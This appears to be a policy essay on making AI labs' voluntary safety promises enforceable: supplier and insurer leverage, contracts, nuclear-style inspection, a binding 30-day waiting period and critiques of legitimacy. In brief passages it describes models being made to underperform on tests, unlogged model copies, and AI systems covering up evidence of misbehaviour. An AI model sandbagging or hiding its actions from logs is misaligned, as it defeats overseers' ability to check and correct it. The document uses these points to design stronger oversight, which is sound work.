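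A supplier that has invested in a lab would lose money by cutting it off, while one that competes with the lab might welcome an excuse to do so. Suppliers should therefore act only after an independent body has found a breach, and their contracts with the lab could say so in advance. A cutoff would hurt Google less than a lab that relies on outside suppliers, because Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud. Each supplier would also have to decide alone, since a joint refusal among competitors could be an illegal boycott.

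Insurers have a clearer interest in preventing accidents because they pay for the damage. They could charge more to a lab that failed an inspection, or refuse to cover it. But in late 2025 several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. An insurer that doesn't cover the damage gains nothing by inspecting the lab. The richest labs could also pay many claims themselves.

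Large customers could require proof of compliance before renewing a contract. A bank or hospital has good reason to avoid a model that might attack its systems, but less reason to care whether the developer waited before using that model for research. Customers may even punish a developer for restraint. In February 2026 the US defence secretary moved to stop military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

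Staff are harder to replace than customers, and they face less legal risk than companies do if they act together to refuse work. But many own shares that would lose value if their lab fell behind. They are more likely to act if an outside evaluator has already confirmed that the lab broke its commitment.

### From a promise to a legal duty

A promise on a company's website usually gives nobody the right to sue for breach of contract. A lab could create that right by signing a contract with an evaluator, a supplier or a foundation set up for the purpose. The contract could require binding arbitration of disputes, as the Bangladesh Accord did.

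A large penalty may be hard to enforce in American courts, which uphold an agreed payment only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. An evaluator loses almost nothing when a lab uses a model too early. English law has allowed larger sums since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, as long as the sum protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. The lab and the evaluator could therefore choose English law to govern their contract.

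The law on deceptive statements applies even without a contract. In 1998 the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike in California over its public claims about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held in 2002 that such claims could count as advertising, and Nike settled the following year, agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labour monitoring group. California has since required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property themselves, which would make it harder to bring a similar case over an AI lab's safety claims.

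The FTC can also act against companies that deceive consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that settled the first deadlines under the White House Accord, as Stan reports. He knows the labs' promises well, but might hesitate to sue companies over a scheme his own task force oversees.

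Deception law would probably cover a lab that secretly broke its waiting period while claiming to keep it, but it would not cover one that openly cancelled the period. Investors can also sue over false statements, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. Courts often dismiss such suits if the statement was only a vague aspiration, so a precise promise carries more legal risk for the lab.

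SB 53 goes further for the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks and about compliance. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

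Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Under SB 53, a lab could make a waiting period enforceable by putting it in the framework the law requires, but a promise made only in a separate voluntary policy may not be enforceable. A lab can also amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

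In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to adopt a safety framework, follow it and, with some exceptions, use independent external evaluators. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A company could be fined for breaking the AI Act but not the code, though a signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. The fines can be thousands of times larger than California's. It is unclear whether they could apply to a model that a lab uses only internally, because the Act's research exemption is disputed.

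### Inspection by rivals in the nuclear industry

American nuclear companies face private inspections backed by pressure from an insurer and a regulator. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are confidential, but company heads learn one another's results. The industry's mutual insurer, which requires its members to belong to INPO, can also charge higher premiums to plants with poor grades.

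INPO's inspections were not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the government regulator had to shut it in 1987 after operators slept on duty. Further criticism from INPO then helped force out the owner's senior executives.

Nuclear companies have a financial interest in one another's safety, because after a major accident at one plant, federal law can make the owners of every other reactor contribute more than $150 million per reactor. Frontier labs have no such shared liability. Nuclear companies also compete less than labs do, so they could safely show one another their methods. Anthropic would be much less willing to admit OpenAI's engineers, since it redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers. Labs could use an insurer and regular grades as the nuclear industry does, but they would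 need neutral inspectors.

### A waiting period that someone could enforce

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research is a good candidate for a binding rule because it is specific and Amodei already wants a law to limit the speed of AI's self-improvement. The hypothetical design below lengthens the wait to 30 days because METR took three weeks just to test OpenAI's monitoring. Each lab would sign its own contract with an independent foundation and would be bound by it regardless of what its rivals did, which lowers the antitrust risk.

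| Part | Proposed term | How a lab might evade it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | No use of the new model, for 30 days, in research to make AI more capable; safety tests may go ahead | Label capabilities research as safety work, or train an older model on the new one's answers | List the permitted tests in advance and cover the model's outputs |
| Trigger | A set improvement on the evaluator's private tests, or training that used over 10^26 operations | Release many small upgrades internally, or make the model underperform on tests | Add up all gains since the last wait, and let evaluators retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities |
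| Evidence | Live copies of usage logs, computing records and staff interviews | Run an unlogged copy, or redact the records | Compare the logs with total computing use, and show the panel everything |
| Decision-maker | Three experts, appointed in advance, who rule within 21 days | Challenge the panel or bury it in documents | Suspend the disputed use until the ruling |
| Penalty | $1 billion from a deposit, and a 60-day wait for the next model | Treat the money as a business cost, or contest it in court | Raise the sum with revenue, and choose English law |
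| Exit | Six months' public notice, with existing models still covered | Give notice permanently, or move the research to an affiliate | Cancel a notice if the lab stays, and bind affiliates |

The trigger would probably cause the most disputes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a specified capability level appears, which is the right aim but depends on honest testing. A limit on computing power is easier to measure, but a lab might make a model much better at research with relatively little extra training. Using both tests would catch some cases that one alone would miss. The clock should start when a saved version of the model first meets either condition, because a lab could otherwise keep training the model and never declare it finished.

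Logs could also be unreliable because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR argues that labs should protect the tools that record the systems' actions as critical security systems. The foundation should therefore keep its own copy of the logs where neither the lab's staff nor its models can access it.

The $1 billion penalty is based on the assumptions that a month's head start is worth $500 million and that evaluators catch half of all breaches. SB 53 allows at most $1 million for one violation. The longer wait for the next model may deter a rich lab more than the financial penalty, because it takes away the time the lab gained. Neither would stop a lab that expected a breach to give it a permanent lead.

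A six-month notice period would prevent a lab from leaving just as an especially capable model finished training. The lab could still time its departure around a model it expected to build later, but the public notice would at least give rivals, customers and governments six months to ask why it wanted to leave.

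## Who gave the rule-makers the right to make rules?

A large enough penalty can make a lab keep a rule, but it doesn't show that anyone had the right to impose the rule. Political theorists call that right legitimacy. A lab can promise better conduct without anyone's permission, but it is harder to see what entitles a few labs to decide how much danger other people should accept from AI, or how long they should wait for its benefits. Unions and professions have faced milder versions of this problem, and some have responded by giving outsiders some control.

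### Three grounds for a right to rule

A rule-maker can justify its authority by pointing to the consent of the people it binds, the say it gives everyone the rule affects, or its good results. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, groups such arguments under two phrases from Abraham Lincoln. Government "by the people" has input legitimacy because its decisions come from the people's own preferences, while government "for the people" has output legitimacy because it solves problems that people could not solve alone. Consent and a say are both sources of input legitimacy.

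The grounds for claiming a right to make rules can conflict. If every party must agree, nobody can complain that a rule was forced on them, but the search for agreement may block any effective rule. A decision made in one country can also harm people in another who had no vote on it. In Scharpf's example, Germany's central bank could set interest rates with German voters' support and put people out of work in France. Decisions by a lab in San Francisco can affect people in many more countries.

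Rule-makers cannot realistically get their authority from a vote of everyone affected. Buchanan and Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the world lacks the shared institutions and political community that global democracy would need. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* also rejects the idea that being affected by a rule in itself entitles someone to a democratic vote on it.

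Buchanan and Keohane propose a more modest standard. An institution should not persist in serious injustice, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and should follow its own procedures. It should also give outsiders enough information to challenge its decisions and even its goals. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls the openness and accountability of the process "throughput" legitimacy, and on this view people can have a real say in decisions without a vote.

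Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies that states set up, such as the World Trade Organization. A group of companies that no state has authorised presumably has to do at least as much to justify its right to make rules.

### Actors, workers and doctors

SAG-AFTRA's members elect their leaders, so there is a good case that the people bound by Global Rule One consented to it. The case is weaker for an actor who joined because the best jobs were union jobs, since consent counts for less when refusing means giving up a lot. Foreign performers have no vote, though the rule can affect them. A Czech actor might gain a part that a member turns down, or lose one if the producer cancels the shoot. But the union only tells its own members when to withhold their work, and it is hard to see why non-members should have a vote on that.

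The International Transport Workers' Federation went further in the Viking dispute when it told Estonian unions not to negotiate for jobs on the *Rosella*. Those unions had some voice in the federation's policy because they belonged to it, but an unemployed Estonian sailor outside the unions had none.

Framework agreements cover many workers who belong to no union and never chose the people who signed. Their lack of choice matters little while an agreement only adds protections, because few workers would object to a promise that their employer won't punish them for organising. It matters more when a complaint competes with the signatories' other work. For example, the German union that would not raise a foreign worker's case during the final phase of pay talks was accountable to its German members.

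The Bangladesh Accord gave workers' representatives more control. Unions and brands had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. But workers whose factories closed probably lost out, so anyone who justifies such rules by their good results has to consider who gained and who lost.

Professions usually claim the right to make rules because they know more than their clients. Another surgeon, for example, can judge a surgeon's technique more easily than a patient can. But professions can also use their expertise as a pretext for protecting their incomes, as American engineers did when they banned competition on price in the name of safety.

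Britain changed who governs its doctors partly for this reason. Doctors used to elect many members of the General Medical Council. A public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered about 250 patients, concluded in 2004 that the council had been too ready to protect the profession. Since 2009 doctors have elected none of its members, and half have been lay people, to give patients more control over the rules that bind doctors.

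Scharpf observes that unions and professional associations either have little power over their members or exercise their power "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws when members refuse to comply. A legislature can take back doctors' powers if it dislikes how they use them. No legislature gave AI labs the power to write their own safety frameworks, though one could restrict that power.

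### What can the labs claim?

The labs have the clearest claim to consent, because each chose to make its promises. But a company's consent can't replace the consent of the people it endangers. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to the risk that OpenAI's agents would attack it.

Dario Amodei relies mainly on results. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI companies face a crisis of trust and can end it only by delivering benefits such as a cure for cancer. A cure might make the public trust Anthropic more, but it would not show that Anthropic should decide how much risk the public runs, just as a successful drug does not entitle its maker to approve the next one.

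Restraint has produced modest results so far. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, points out that Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic's own proposal implies that an adequate wait is at least four times as long as the one it has adopted. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins improving itself in earnest. At 14 days each, the six waits would total only 12 weeks.

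### Karpf: an industry should not police itself

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that good intentions give way to commercial pressure. This objection is harder to dismiss because Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere. Amodei warned of a race to the bottom but was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. In Karpf's view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way.

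Karpf expects embedded evaluators to fail for a similar reason. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf predicts that an evaluator with the same skills, sitting among Anthropic's engineers on a fifth of that salary, will eventually apply for a job there. Matching the engineers' pay would require money from people deeply invested in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

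Amodei agrees with part of this. He told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with leaving AI companies to govern themselves (Fortune, 2026). Karpf replies that Amodei supports only the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. That charge fits Amodei's November 2026 proposals less well, because they would impose a longer wait than Anthropic's own and could stop the company from training a model. But proposing a law puts little burden on a company until Congress acts.

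It is too early to judge the prediction about evaluators. Apollo Research complained publicly when OpenAI narrowed its access, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, and Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR rather than the reverse. But the first pilots have lasted only weeks or months, and Karpf's argument is about what happens over years. Long-term funding from several independent sources and a one- or two-year ban on joining a lab they have assessed would reduce evaluators' temptation to favor the labs.

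### Sacks: the rules protect the leaders

David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, thinks the leading labs want rules that keep competitors out. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026 he warned that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. He also objected to concentrating control of a powerful technology in a small group. After Amodei's September essay, he told the labs to stop seeking an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

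The argument about cost is sound but limited. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million, that would equal 10% of a year's revenue for a start-up that earns $50 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a figure Kahn cites.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and favour smaller competitors. Many of the laws it has supported exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a certain level, or cover only the most advanced models. This protects small start-ups, but a well-funded newcomer that built a model as good as Anthropic's would face the full set of rules just as it became a serious rival. Legislators could phase the rules in for such companies, but a new developer's model can be as dangerous as an established company's.

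Kahn also replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates them more heavily than the federal government regulates AI labs. Restaurants are a poor comparison because they cost so little to open. Kahn's other example, the car industry, is closer. It is fairly concentrated, but Kahn doubts that safety rules are the main reason.

Questions about either side's motives don't settle much. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks himself came from wealthy technology circles, while Anthropic was raising billions to advance a technology it said it feared.

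It is hard to satisfy both Karpf and Sacks. Voluntary promises leave companies policing themselves, but a law that ended self-policing would create the barrier to entry that Sacks fears.

### Rost: nobody outside can contest a change

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems for overseeing AI against six requirements from political theory. The voluntary commitments did worst. The table compares them with the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices that use AI.

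| Requirement | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: reasons that people bound by a decision could accept | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: a duty to answer to a body that can impose consequences | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: outside power to correct or stop a system | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination: a way for affected people to challenge decisions | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
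| Subsidiarity: decisions at the lowest level that works | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: oversight that survives the failure of one part | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

Rost's central complaint is that, under the commitments, a lab decides what counts as a danger, chooses the test and judges whether it has passed. The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination explains why a lab's good behaviour does not solve this problem. A tenant whose landlord can evict her on a whim is in his power even if he never does. People outside a lab are in a similar position if the lab can weaken its safeguards whenever it likes.

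Rost gave all the ratings alone and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. The study also can't show whether oversight is weak because the models are so capable or because the labs designed weak commitments. Some of the ratings look too harsh as of December 2026. Rost describes self-reporting without outside verification as the only form of accountability, but METR has since worked inside Anthropic, and the EU's AI Office can now impose fines under the AI Act. "Strained" might be a fairer rating for accountability. The rating for non-domination still seems right, because an evaluator can criticise a change to a lab's framework but can't block it.

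A private rule can pass these tests. Under the Bangladesh Accord, which no parliament enacted, unions could take a brand to a tribunal. It is also acceptable for a lab to revise its rules. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to revise even their goals, provided that outsiders can obtain the relevant information and contest the terms. They suggest borrowing from the way government agencies publish draft rules and invite comments. Anthropic could, for instance, publish each proposed change 60 days before it took effect and answer the main objections. An independent panel with power to reject changes would address much more of Rost's complaint.

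### Does restraint need permission?

One reply to all three critics is that a lab needs less justification for declining to train a model than for training it, because training it exposes strangers to a risk. An actor may likewise refuse a part without asking the producer's other employees.

This is convincing for a lab that acts alone, but less so for a joint delay, because customers can't turn to a competitor. Amodei wrote in his September essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about AI, a year's delay could lead to many deaths. If signatories also persuaded cloud companies to cut off a lab that never joined, they would be governing an outsider and would need much more than their own consent.

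Pacing also differs from abstaining because the labs keep building and choose how fast. Häggström compares them to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course is to stop. Whether or not the labs should stop, the people affected by their decisions have as much reason to ask who chose the slower pace as they had to ask who chose the faster one.

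A second reply is that the world can't wait for a treaty. Governments began negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and adopted it in 1982, but it took effect only in 1994. An AI treaty negotiated at that pace would arrive after many generations of models. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may deserve support despite serious defects if there is no workable alternative, the situation without it is bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct itself.

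But a state law can also be an alternative to a private rule, though it can't do everything a treaty could. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, within nine months of the bill's introduction. The argument from urgency also gets weaker the longer a temporary rule lasts. A private pact that relies on that argument should expire after a year or two unless a body with outside members renews it.

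### Who is absent?

| Absent group | How joint pacing would affect it | What including it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs | American labs would set their delays by how far behind the Chinese labs are | Beijing's approval, inspections on both sides and terms that don't assume a permanent American lead |
| Users outside the United States | They would get new models later and could lose access to existing ones | Seats for representatives from several regions, and notice before a withdrawal |
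| The general public | It would bear the risk of an accident and wait longer for benefits | Lay members, published reasons and a right to object before a rule changes |

Leaving out Chinese labs makes a rule less effective as well as less fair. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Frontend Code Arena, a site that ranks AI models. Sacks treated this as a reason to regulate less, but it is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement that includes the model's developer.

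Zhipu's signature on the Seoul commitments shows that a Chinese lab will sometimes accept an invitation. A pacing agreement would be harder to accept, because Amodei wants to keep American export controls while the two governments negotiate. Chinese labs have little reason to accept a rule that they think exists to keep them in second place. Sharing reports of dangerous incidents would be a more promising start, since both sides would benefit no matter which was ahead.

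Users in friendly countries also depend on decisions made in America. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government, partly because of the American restrictions on Fable 5 in June, was assessing what harm losing access to frontier models would do to the country. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that Amodei sought an antitrust waiver from the US government, while Europe had nobody to ask. Washington could therefore approve a slowdown that also affected Europeans, although European competition law would still apply to the slowdown.

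Deciding who should speak for the public is harder. Clothing workers had unions that could sign the Bangladesh Accord, but people at risk from AI have no comparable organisation. METR's staff know a great deal about the danger, but nobody chose them to represent anyone, and Sacks accuses METR of being too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. The General Medical Council is a better model. An AI foundation could reserve half its seats for lay members and let consumer groups and public bodies in several countries choose them. The lay members would need access to confidential evidence, or the labs' experts would dominate decisions. A larger board would be slower, so it should set the rules in advance and leave urgent rulings to a small panel.

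### Do private rules delay laws or lead to them?

The remaining reply to the critics is that private rules can prepare the way for public ones, as they did for California's SB 53. Several labs had already published safety frameworks when the state legislature took up the bill in 2025. According to the law's findings, major developers had made this a best practice, but their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. The legislature then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. Anthropic supported the bill, and The Decoder links that support to Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

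The labs' experience gave legislators a tested idea and made it harder for companies to call that idea unworkable. It may also have limited how much SB 53 required. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires labs to write, publish and follow the kind of document that the leading ones already had.

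In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that only 14% of the commercial websites in its main sample posted any notice of what they did with personal information. Companies responded with model policies and privacy seals. In July 1999 the FTC advised Congress against a general online privacy law for the time being, because it thought self-regulation was making progress.

The FTC's next survey, in 2000, found that only 20% of the sites in its random sample even partly met all four of its basic privacy standards. Only 8% displayed a seal. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law, but a new chairman dropped the request in 2001. More than two decades later, Congress had not passed a general privacy law. Self-regulation was only one cause, along with business lobbying and a change of administration. But the FTC had cited it as a reason to wait in 1999, when the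 agency's support for a law might have mattered most.

California's legislators could read the frameworks that labs had published and see where they fell short, while the FTC relied largely on the hope that more websites would comply. The White House Accord could either inform a law or delay one. Its signatories accept that a law might eventually make sense, but Sacks has already cited the document as proof that companies are taking responsibility. The companies could make delay less likely by publishing their auditors' methods and main findings in 2027, so that Congress can see which commitments work well enough to become law.
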